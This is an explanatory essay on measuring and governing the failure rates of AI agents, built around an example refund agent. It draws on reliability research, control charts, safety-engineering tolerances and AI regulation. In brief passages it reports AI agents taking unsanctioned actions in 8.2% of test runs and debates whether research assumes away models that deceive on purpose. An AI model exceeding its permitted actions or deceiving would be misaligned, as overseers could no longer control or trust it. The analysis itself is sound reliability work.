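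Repeated runs contain more information. For a task with constant hazard rate $\lambda$, the chance of succeeding twice at length $t$ is

$$e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda(2t)},$$

which is also the chance of succeeding once at length $2t$. The equality survives averaging over tasks with different values of $\lambda$. So if hazard rates are constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks, however mixed the tasks are. If hazard rates fall during a task, it should do better on the single two-hour attempt. If they rise, it should do better on the pair.

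Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling hazard rate. In the older of two data releases, runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where it pointed to a rising rate for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way. When the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, it pointed to a rising rate for none of ten models.

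Merlet Echavarría similarly found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under constant hazard rates, it would be four times shorter.

These results don't establish that agents deteriorate as they work. They assume that one-hour and two-hour tasks contain the same mixture of difficulty, and that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Neither assumption can be checked with METR's data. A model's difficulties might also grow faster than the time a person needs, which would look just like a rising hazard rate. Settling the matter would take repeated runs of the same task cut to several lengths. (Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, though the constant-hazard case above is easy to verify by hand.)

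Estimates of a model's time horizon are least certain at the high success rates that matter most to a business. Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes if its hazard rate were constant, but 15 seconds if $k = 0.6$. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit about equally well, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Kwa and colleagues said that they had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95%.

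### Where METR's measurements stand

METR has since enlarged its task set to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 of 320 minutes on the new set, compared with 289 minutes on the old one. In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

In May 2026, METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That figure is only a lower bound, and it cannot be used to predict how often the model would complete a week-long task.

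### Do long runs fail at random?

Some failures happen in every run, while others would disappear if the agent tried again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by splitting a model's error over repeated runs into

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

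Suppose the refund agent ought to approve a certain claim and does so in a share $q$ of its runs. Score an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and the variance is $q(1-q)$. They add up to $1-q$, the failure rate, so the incoherence is simply $q$. An agent that always refuses the claim has an incoherence of zero, and one that refuses it in 5% of runs has an incoherence of 95%. Over many claims, the measure equals the chance that a second run succeeds where the first one failed. (Many of the paper's results use a different formula, based on the probabilities of the answers, but its authors report the same pattern with squared error.)

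Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tests covered science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore also split the runs of each science question and software task at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate on average, but they were still clearly more incoherent, meaning their failures were less consistent.

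Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. In a separate toy experiment, models learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the remaining error was mostly variance.

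Hägele and colleagues suggest that as AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason they give is that small deviations accumulate over a trajectory unless something corrects them, and an agent often can't undo what it has done. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in their tests, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as paying a refund.

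The paper drew quick criticism on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so that nearly all of its error is incoherent, and questions why that should reassure anyone. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that having so little bias does seem much better, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligent systems.

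Both are partly right. Low bias is good, but we can't tell from the incoherence score whether bias is low, because the score is only a ratio. When an agent's success rate on a single claim rises from 80% to 99%, its incoherence score also rises from 80% to 99%. A larger model may therefore be more incoherent only because it has stopped making systematic mistakes.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion. This objection seems right about wrong goals. The tests had known answers, and Hägele and colleagues say they don't believe the models were trained towards a seriously wrong objective. They add that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. The post that mentioned the rock also objects that the paper basically assumes away models that deceive on purpose. Measurements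 on ordinary test questions can't settle how common such models will be.

A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the main finding but objects to treating incoherence as a single problem, because failures with different causes need different fixes. For example, asking the customer a question can clear up an ambiguous message but doesn't remove the randomness in sampling each token.

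The finding about longer runs is still useful to someone operating an agent. If the refund agent's incoherence is 40%, a second run would correctly handle about 40% of the requests that failed the first time. This only helps if the shop can tell which requests failed and the first run hasn't already sent the money.

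## What does it mean to govern uncertainty instead of removing it?

Suppose the shop has corrected every fault it could find, and the refund agent still makes the wrong decision on 1% of its 10,000 monthly requests. Governing uncertainty means lowering the failure rate, limiting the harm each failure does, assigning responsibility for the failures that remain, and comparing the result with a tolerance stated beforehand. The shop needs to do this only for sources of uncertainty it has not completely removed.

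### Four things a shop can do

The expected monthly cost of the agent's failures is

$$N \times p \times c,$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $p$ the failure rate and $c$ the average harm per failure. At £15 per wrong decision, that comes to 10,000 × 0.01 × £15 = £1,500. The table shows what each act might do to it (the effects are invented).

| Act | Example | Failures a month | Cost a month |
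| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a source | Greedy decoding instead of sampling | More or fewer | Higher or lower |
| Lowering the failure rate | A program compares each refund with the price of the order | 50 | £750 |
| Limiting the harm | Customers can appeal with one click, and payments wait a day | 100 | £600 |
| Assigning responsibility | The shop compensates customers, and a named manager reviews the failures | 100 | £1,500, paid by the shop |

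Removing a source of randomness doesn't reliably reduce failures, since greedy decoding can fail more often than sampling. The program that checks the price lowers the failure rate without making the agent less variable.

Assigning responsibility doesn't change the total loss from the agent's errors, but it decides who bears that loss. If the shop does nothing, a customer whose valid claim the agent refused bears the loss, and many of these customers won't complain. If a manager has to read the failure reports and has the authority to switch the agent off, the shop has a reason to act on them.

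A tolerance might be at most 50 wrong decisions in 10,000, at most one of them over £200, and every wrong refusal put right within two days. Without numbers of this kind, a shop with 100 failures a month and a shop with 1,000 could both claim to be governing their agents. (Showing that an agent meets its tolerance takes a lot of testing.)

In *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, Elliott (2025) argues that designing AI to minimise uncertainty can be undesirable because public decisions often need discretion. That seems right when an official departs from a rule for a good reason, but it doesn't justify letting a pseudo-random draw decide between two identical claims.

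### When to leave a process alone

A century ago, factories had to decide which failures to respond to. Around 1920, Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, found that repeatedly adjusting a manufacturing process could make its output more variable. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company gave the problem to the physicist Walter Shewhart, who devised the control chart in 1924.

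Shewhart divided variation into two kinds. Chance causes produce the random variation that belongs to the process itself. Assignable causes are particular disturbances that somebody can find and remove, such as a worn tool. The statistician W. Edwards Deming later called them common and special causes. (A common cause of variation is not the same thing as a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together.)

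A control chart plots results in the order they occurred, with lines three standard deviations above and below the average. A point outside the lines is a reason to investigate. Shewhart chose three because, in his experience, it roughly balanced the costs of false alarms and of missing real problems. He also treated seven points in a row on the same side of the average as a sign that the process might have shifted.

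The refund agent averages 100 failures a month. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, so the lines are at about 70 and 130. A month with 118 failures needs no special explanation, but a month with 160 probably has one, such as an edit to the policy text. If nothing has changed, the chance that seven given months are all above average is only about 1 in 128.

Counting failures daily instead of monthly gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The agent fails 3.3 times on an average day, and the upper line is at 8.8. Small counts have a long tail of high values, so a stable agent would still cross the line two or three times a year. According to the dictionary, Shewhart knew about this problem and kept his three standard deviations anyway.

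Shewhart held that once only common causes remain, nobody can reduce the variation further without introducing a new process. A manager who wants fewer than 100 failures a month therefore has to change something general, such as the model, the data it sees or the checks on its output. Asking what was special about last month's failures won't help. Shewhart also insisted that only a stable process allows predictions. A measured failure rate of 1% can be used to forecast next month's rate only if the provider doesn't replace the model.

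### Why correcting every miss makes things worse

Deming used a funnel to show how adjustment can backfire. Someone drops marbles through it one at a time, trying to get them to stop on a target, and they scatter even if the funnel never moves. Pyzdek, in *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, quotes Deming's rules for aiming. The best rule for a stable process is to point the funnel at the target and leave it there. It is tempting instead to measure each miss and move the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction.

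Let $a_t$ be the funnel's distance from the target at drop $t$, and let $e_t$ be the random error of that drop. The errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The marble comes to rest at $z_t = a_t + e_t$. If the funnel stays on the target, $a_t$ is always zero and the variance of $z_t$ is $\sigma^2$. If the person corrects every miss,

$$a_t = a_{t-1} - z_{t-1} = a_{t-1} - (a_{t-1} + e_{t-1}) = -e_{t-1},$$

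so the next marble comes to rest at

$$z_t = e_t - e_{t-1}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(z_t) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2.$$

The new error is independent of the old one, so the correction can't cancel it. The correction only adds the old error back with its sign reversed, which doubles the variance and increases the typical miss by about 41%.

Another of Deming's rules is to set the funnel over the spot where the last marble came to rest. Then $z_t = z_{t-1} + e_t$, so the variance grows with every drop and the marbles wander away from the target. Pyzdek's example is a chain of workers in which each trains the next. An agent that saved its own decisions and treated the latest as a precedent could drift in much the same way.

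The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a version with a toy catapult. The shots varied most when volunteers adjusted their aim as they saw fit. They varied much less once the team stopped the catapult from moving and agreed on one way to hold and launch it.

The result depends on the errors being independent. If successive errors have a correlation of $\rho$, correcting every miss gives a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ when $\rho$ is above 0.5. A chemical plant running hot now will probably still be running hot in a minute, so turning down the heat makes sense. *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) points out that continuous process industries had used active control with excellent results for decades, and that the conditions of Deming's experiment don't often occur there.

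### Rewriting the prompt after each failure

A developer who edits the agent's instructions after every failure may be moving the funnel. Suppose the agent sometimes approves and sometimes refuses borderline claims about damaged goods. It refuses one it should have approved, so the developer adds a line telling it to give customers the benefit of the doubt. A week later it approves one it should have refused, so the developer adds a line telling it to insist on a photograph. Both failures were chance results, but the new lines apply to all 10,000 requests.

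In *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) use the term "prompt cascade" for what happens when teams add local instructions, such as "be polite" or "do not promise refunds", until nobody can safely edit the prompt. They recommend moving some of these constraints into ordinary code and using smaller prompts with explicit tests.

The effect of editing a prompt is harder to predict than the effect of moving the funnel. Moving the funnel three centimetres shifts every later marble by exactly three centimetres, but nobody knows in advance which of a model's decisions a new sentence will change, or by how much. An edit could halve the failure rate or triple it.

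A developer can also learn much more from a failed run than from the position of a marble. The trajectory may show that the policy text has the wrong rule for split deliveries. Correcting that rule after a single failure isn't tampering, because the fault would affect every such order. If the cause isn't obvious, the developer can rerun the request in a test copy of the shop. Nineteen failures in 20 reruns suggest a fault in the rule or in how the model interprets it, while one failure in 20 suggests chance. The control chart alone can't distinguish these cases, because both can produce the same steady 1% failure rate.

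### How other fields set a tolerance

The chart shows whether the agent's failure rate has changed, but not whether the rate is acceptable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has dealt with that question for decades. Its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, treats risk as a combination of likelihood and harm, as NIST does, so the shop can't judge a 1% failure rate without knowing what happens when the agent fails.

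British law requires employers to make many workplace risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The definition comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Health and Safety Executive gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

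This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under that comparison, the shop had no reason to pay £5 per claim for courier scans that saved it £3. If the scans prevented injuries valued at £3, the employer would probably have to pay for them, because £5 is not grossly disproportionate to £3. HSE has no fixed ratio, but the larger the risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before an employer can refuse a safety measure.

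HSE also states that "ALARP does not represent zero risk". Some harm will occur even when an employer has done everything the law requires, and only stopping the activity would eliminate the risk. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* traces this outlook to a 1988 document on nuclear power stations, in which HSE set out to replace the idea that things are either safe or not safe.

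Engineers often need a number to design to. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades a safeguard by how reliably it has to work. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains that engineers choose one of four safety integrity levels (SIL) by comparing the existing risk with the risk they accept. For a safeguard that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 means that it fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

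Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and its owner will accept an explosion once every 20,000 years. The shut-off system may then fail on at most one in 2,000 of those occasions, which requires SIL 3. The standard also regulates how engineers develop and test the system because, as Lundteigen notes, reliability calculations can't always include systematic faults, such as a mistake in the software.

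In aviation, the tolerance depends on the severity of the failure. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large airplanes, gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
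| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. The guidance treats the figures as a supplement to engineering judgment. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely calculations show it to be. For this purpose, several failures count as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent.

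The refund shop can use the same method with its own numbers. It could accept a clumsy reply in one case in 20, a wrong decision on a £20 order in one in 200, and a wrong payment of more than £1,000 in one in a million. It could also require that no single mistake by the model can cause a large payment. A second copy of the same model would probably not be a reliable safeguard, because both copies might misread the policy in the same way.

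### What the rules for AI require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, contains no figures like these. An organisation can respond to a risk by mitigating it, transferring it (to an insurer, for example), avoiding it or accepting it. Organisations that follow the framework also document the residual risk to the system's buyers and end users. A company that sold refund agents and followed the framework would therefore tell the shop what could still go wrong, but the framework sets no limit on how much of that risk is acceptable.

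The European Union's AI Act makes risk management a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance.

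Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider must declare the levels of accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may involve backup systems. None of this requires identical output, so a high-risk system could presumably word its answers differently each time, as long as it stayed as accurate as the provider declared.

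The two articles therefore call for a stated tolerance without specifying its level. They allow for some remaining risk, but the provider must reduce risk through design before relying on warnings to users.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The National Law Review reports that the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. An agent that only decides refunds for an online shop probably isn't high-risk, so the shop would have to set its tolerance without guidance from either article.

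### The stochastic tax

Checks, retries and human reviews cost money every month. In *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026) call the recurring cost of keeping an agent within acceptable bounds its stochastic tax. They distinguish it from agentic technical debt, the accumulated result of shortcuts such as a tangled prompt or an undocumented tool. A team can remove this debt by cleaning up the system. Debt raises the tax, but they argue that some tax remains even without debt.

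The average tax per transaction is

$$\overline{ST} = \frac{C_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{monitor}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{escalate}} + C_{\text{revalidate}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{token}} + C_{\text{security}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of completed transactions. The eight costs are testing, monitoring, retries and repairs, cases passed to people, retesting after changes, delays, computing, and security. Hydari and colleagues model each cost $k$ as

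$$C_k = (F_k + V_k N)\,(1 + \beta_k D)\,\Psi_k.$$

$F_k$ is a fixed monthly amount and $V_k$ is an amount per transaction. $D$ measures the debt from 0 to 1, and $\beta_k$ is how strongly debt raises that cost. $\Psi_k$ accounts for conditions such as the number of users and tools, workflow length and the agent's autonomy.

Their example is an imaginary agent that reads invoices, checks the suppliers and schedules payments. The eight fixed costs add up to $1,230 a month and the variable costs to 41.5 cents per invoice. With 1,000 invoices a month, no debt and $\Psi_k = 1$, the tax is $(1{,}230 + 415)/1{,}000$, or about $1.65 per invoice. Other cases look like this:

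| Invoices a month | No debt | Low debt (D = 0.1) | High debt (D = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $1.65 | $1.81 | $2.63 |
| 10,000 | $0.69 | $0.75 | $1.08 |

The larger operation uses three times as many tools and data sources but pays less per invoice because it spreads the fixed costs over more invoices. Its total bill is still higher, at $6,864 a month without debt, and high debt would add nearly $4,000 a month.

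Hydari and colleagues say the figures are illustrative. The tax stays positive without debt because they gave $F_k$ and $V_k$ positive values, so the example isn't evidence for their claim. The claim is still plausible, since a shop with an agent without debt would want to test the agent after a model update.

It is less clear how much of the tax comes from stochastic behaviour. Hydari and colleagues define the tax as the burden that non-determinism adds, but their formula counts the whole cost of these activities. In the example, the largest variable cost is tokens and computing, at 20 of the 41.5 cents per invoice. A deterministic agent would need most of that too, as well as testing. To find out how much randomness adds to its costs, a company would have to compare the agent with a deterministic one doing the same job.

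The stochastic tax also leaves out the harm from failures that get past the checks. The refund agent's wrong decisions cost £1,500 a month, or 15p per request. A shop that looked only at the tax could lower it by cancelling the checks, but the failures would then cost more, so it needs to watch both amounts. Hydari and colleagues add that a manager should track rare but severe failures separately, because averages represent them poorly.

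### Harms that nobody has listed

Setting a tolerance assumes that somebody can say what might go wrong and roughly how often. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, applies the distinction to AI and predicts surprises that even prudent risk management could not anticipate.

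Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, uses the distinction between risk and uncertainty to object to current regulation. Generative AI is complex and changeable, and people use it within social systems that are just as hard to predict. Rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses, redress after harm occurs, and insurance.

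The objection does identify a gap. Article 9 of the AI Act starts from known and reasonably foreseeable risks, which by definition exclude a complete surprise. (It also tells providers to evaluate risks that come to light through monitoring after the system is on the market, but by then somebody may have suffered the harm.)

Safety engineers can still address this gap, because limiting harm doesn't always require a list of causes. The FAA recommends safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". Under one of its brake rules, a single failure may at most double an airplane's stopping distance, so nobody has to work out every circumstance in which the failure could happen. For evacuation equipment, the FAA says the probability of the various scenarios can't be determined, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

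In the same way, a daily limit on refunds would hold whether the agent overpaid because of a random draw, a software fault or a kind of fraud nobody had thought of. But it limits only the money lost to refunds. It wouldn't stop the agent from giving a customer's new address to a violent former partner. Howell is right that no set of safeguards covers everything, but that doesn't mean someone must be able to list everything that could go wrong before any safeguards are added.

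Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that policymakers should address AI risks now even though the risks are hard to quantify. Howell's preferred remedies, insurance and redress, face the same difficulty. An insurer has to set a premium, and if it can't estimate the losses, it will probably cap what it pays or exclude the least predictable harms. Compensation also comes too late for injuries that money can't repair. Insurance and redress can help assign responsibility, but they should supplement efforts to prevent failures.

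### Who answers for an inevitable error?

Another worry is that talk of irreducible uncertainty gives people an excuse to avoid accountability. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised it about ordinary software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm done by computers. Many people contribute to a system, so none seems responsible for the whole. Developers regard bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. Software companies claim the rights of ownership but disclaim liability.

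The barrier about bugs applies to AI. If everyone accepts that programs will have faults, the harm from a particular fault starts to look unavoidable and no one's responsibility. Cooper, Moss, Laufer and Nissenbaum returned to the four barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and found that machine learning raises new versions of them. A company that once blamed a bug can now describe a wrong decision as the expected error of a statistical model.

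This is a serious objection to governing uncertainty, because a stated tolerance can be used as that excuse. The shop could tell a customer that the agent fails 1% of the time, that 1% is within its limits, and that no one did anything wrong.

But the fact that some failures are inevitable doesn't excuse a particular one. HSE accepts that risk can't be zero, yet under *Edwards* the employer has to show that a further precaution would have been grossly disproportionate. Nissenbaum recommended clear standards of care, which would help separate faults that careful work prevents from those it doesn't. She also supported strict liability, which makes producers pay for harm even when they weren't careless. The shop could follow both principles by publishing its tolerance and paying every valid claim that the agent refuses, without making the customer prove that the agent was badly designed.

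Managers also remain accountable under Shewhart's distinction. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* points out that operators can answer only for what they control, and that common-cause problems are management's responsibility. If the agent steadily fails on 1% of requests, the clerk on duty isn't to blame for today's failure. Responsibility lies with the managers who chose the model, decided how much to spend on checks and deployed the agent at that failure rate.

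Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022), argue that the law should consider the distribution of outcomes a system could have produced, as well as the one it did produce. Suppose a customer disputes an AI agent's refusal to give a refund. An investigator could restore the original records in a test environment and run the claim 100 times. If the agent approves it in 95 runs, the refusal came from random variation that the shop chose to allow. If the agent refuses it in all 100, the investigator should examine the written policy and how the model interprets it, and find out who tested them.

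## How can a failure rate be measured, and how low a rate can testing show?

Once the shop has set a tolerance, it has to find out whether the refund agent meets it. The shop can run the agent once on each of several hundred stored requests and count the failures. This estimates the average failure rate, but it doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again on a request it got right.

### Tasks that pass only sometimes

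In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark for coding assistants with 32 cases, which pair each of 16 programming scenarios with two simulated users, one relaxed and one rude. To measure variation between runs, they ran GLM-5.1 five times on every case. The overall quality score barely changed, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.9. But on the automatic checks, 16 individual cases passed in some runs and failed in others, while 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

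In total, 116 of the 160 runs passed, or 72.5%. A tester who ran each case once would probably have reported a similar rate, but couldn't have told the 15 steady cases from the 16 whose results varied between runs. The average stays stable because lucky passes on some cases roughly cancel unlucky failures on others.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on harder work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each of 87 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark five times. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them all five times.

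Newer models also pass a task in one run and fail it in another. Sediqin and colleagues took runs of five recent configurations from the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and treated the earliest run of each task as the recorded result. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same configuration failed in at least one of its five runs. For Claude Fable 5.1, this was true of 21 of 43 recorded passes.

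A recorded pass also tends to overstate how reliable the agent is. Some passes are lucky and some failures are unlucky, so on a rerun, tasks that passed will on average score lower and tasks that failed will score higher. Sediqin and colleagues saw both effects on Agents' Last Exam. A shop that retested only the requests its agent had failed would therefore see an improvement even if nothing had changed.

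Five runs is also a small sample, so some cases that look steady probably aren't. An agent that succeeds on a request 90% of the time will pass all five runs 59% of the time. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the whole exercise on 50 of the 87 tasks with the same model and settings, 46% of the tasks had unstable results, compared with 25% the first time.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

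In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University examined whether more capable models are also more reliable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and file handling, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. They excluded the other 24 because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them.

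Each model ran each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero for all but the reasoning models, which had no such setting and ran at their defaults. Some of the variation in the reasoning models' results may therefore come from ordinary sampling.

Their score for outcome consistency can be written as

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_t \hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. An agent that succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time therefore scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task scores 0.04, although both are 60% accurate. The AgentLens counts would give GLM-5.1 a score of 0.59.

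Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The study also computed an overall reliability score from consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agent's stated confidence predicted success. Over the two years this score rose much less than accuracy did, improving moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely on average, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

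Part of the lag may come from a flaw in the consistency score. An agent that never solves a task gets a perfect score of 1 on it. If a better model solves that task in four of five runs, the score drops to 0.36, although any user would prefer the better model. Rabanser and colleagues consider a related objection, that a sufficiently accurate model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from that. While agents still fail, it matters whether they fail on the same tasks each time or on different ones, because a developer can find and block a fixed set of tasks.

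Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used two benchmarks and one agent program for each, a language model judged the safety violations, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. They also say that a temperature of zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need some randomness to perform best, as one of the three open models in the computer-use experiment seemed to. In addition, with only 26 airline tasks, a 70% success rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, even if every result is perfectly repeatable. Other benchmarks also show that agents are inconsistent, so that finding is solid, but the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends on how one measures it.

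### How precise is a measured rate?

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Another 122 runs would probably have given a different count. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count.

If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the share observed in $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and about 95% of experiments give a share within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. The Wilson interval, which Sediqin and colleagues use for their own results, contains every value of $p$ for which the observed share $\hat p$ is no further away than that. With $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

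$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 10 in 122, this gives an interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. Ten unsanctioned actions would be about the most one could expect by chance if the true rate were 4.5%, and about the fewest if it were 14.4%. The interval extends further above the observed rate of 8.2% than below it because a small count is weaker evidence against a high rate than against a very low one.

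The institute's runs mixed models and settings, so the interval doesn't apply to any single model or setting. For example, one model could account for all ten actions. The interval applies only to a similar mixture, which may not be what anyone plans to use.

For the refund agent, ten failures in 1,000 test requests would give an interval from 0.54% to 1.83%, or between 54 and 183 failures a month, which is too wide a range for a manager to plan staffing around. Ten times as many runs, with 100 failures in 10,000, would give an interval from 0.82% to 1.21%, which is only about three times narrower.

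Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. In the first exercise by Sediqin and colleagues, 78% of the variance in scores came from differences between tasks and 22% from differences between runs of the same task. If $T$ tasks each run $k$ times and $\rho$ is the share of variance between tasks, the runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Tk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Their 435 runs (87 tasks, five times each) therefore say about as much about the average score on tasks of this kind as single runs of 106 different tasks. A tester who wants the average should spend the budget on new tasks. Repeats are for finding out which tasks are unstable.

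### The rule of three

Suppose the agent gets through $n$ test runs without a failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up yet. If the rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

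If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Five clean runs are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%.

The table applies the rule to some rates the shop might want to show, including two from its list of possible tolerances. The last column assumes that the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and that each one counts as a test.

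| Rate to be shown | Clean runs needed | Time in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 200 (a wrong decision on a £20 order) | 600 | About 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in a million (a wrong payment of more than £1,000) | 3 million | 25 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 25,000 years |

These are minimum numbers, because a single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the agent fails once in 30,000 runs, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no further failures, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

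An agent can easily fail such a test unless its true failure rate is far below the rate the test is meant to demonstrate. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the shop allows, the agent has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is only 74%.

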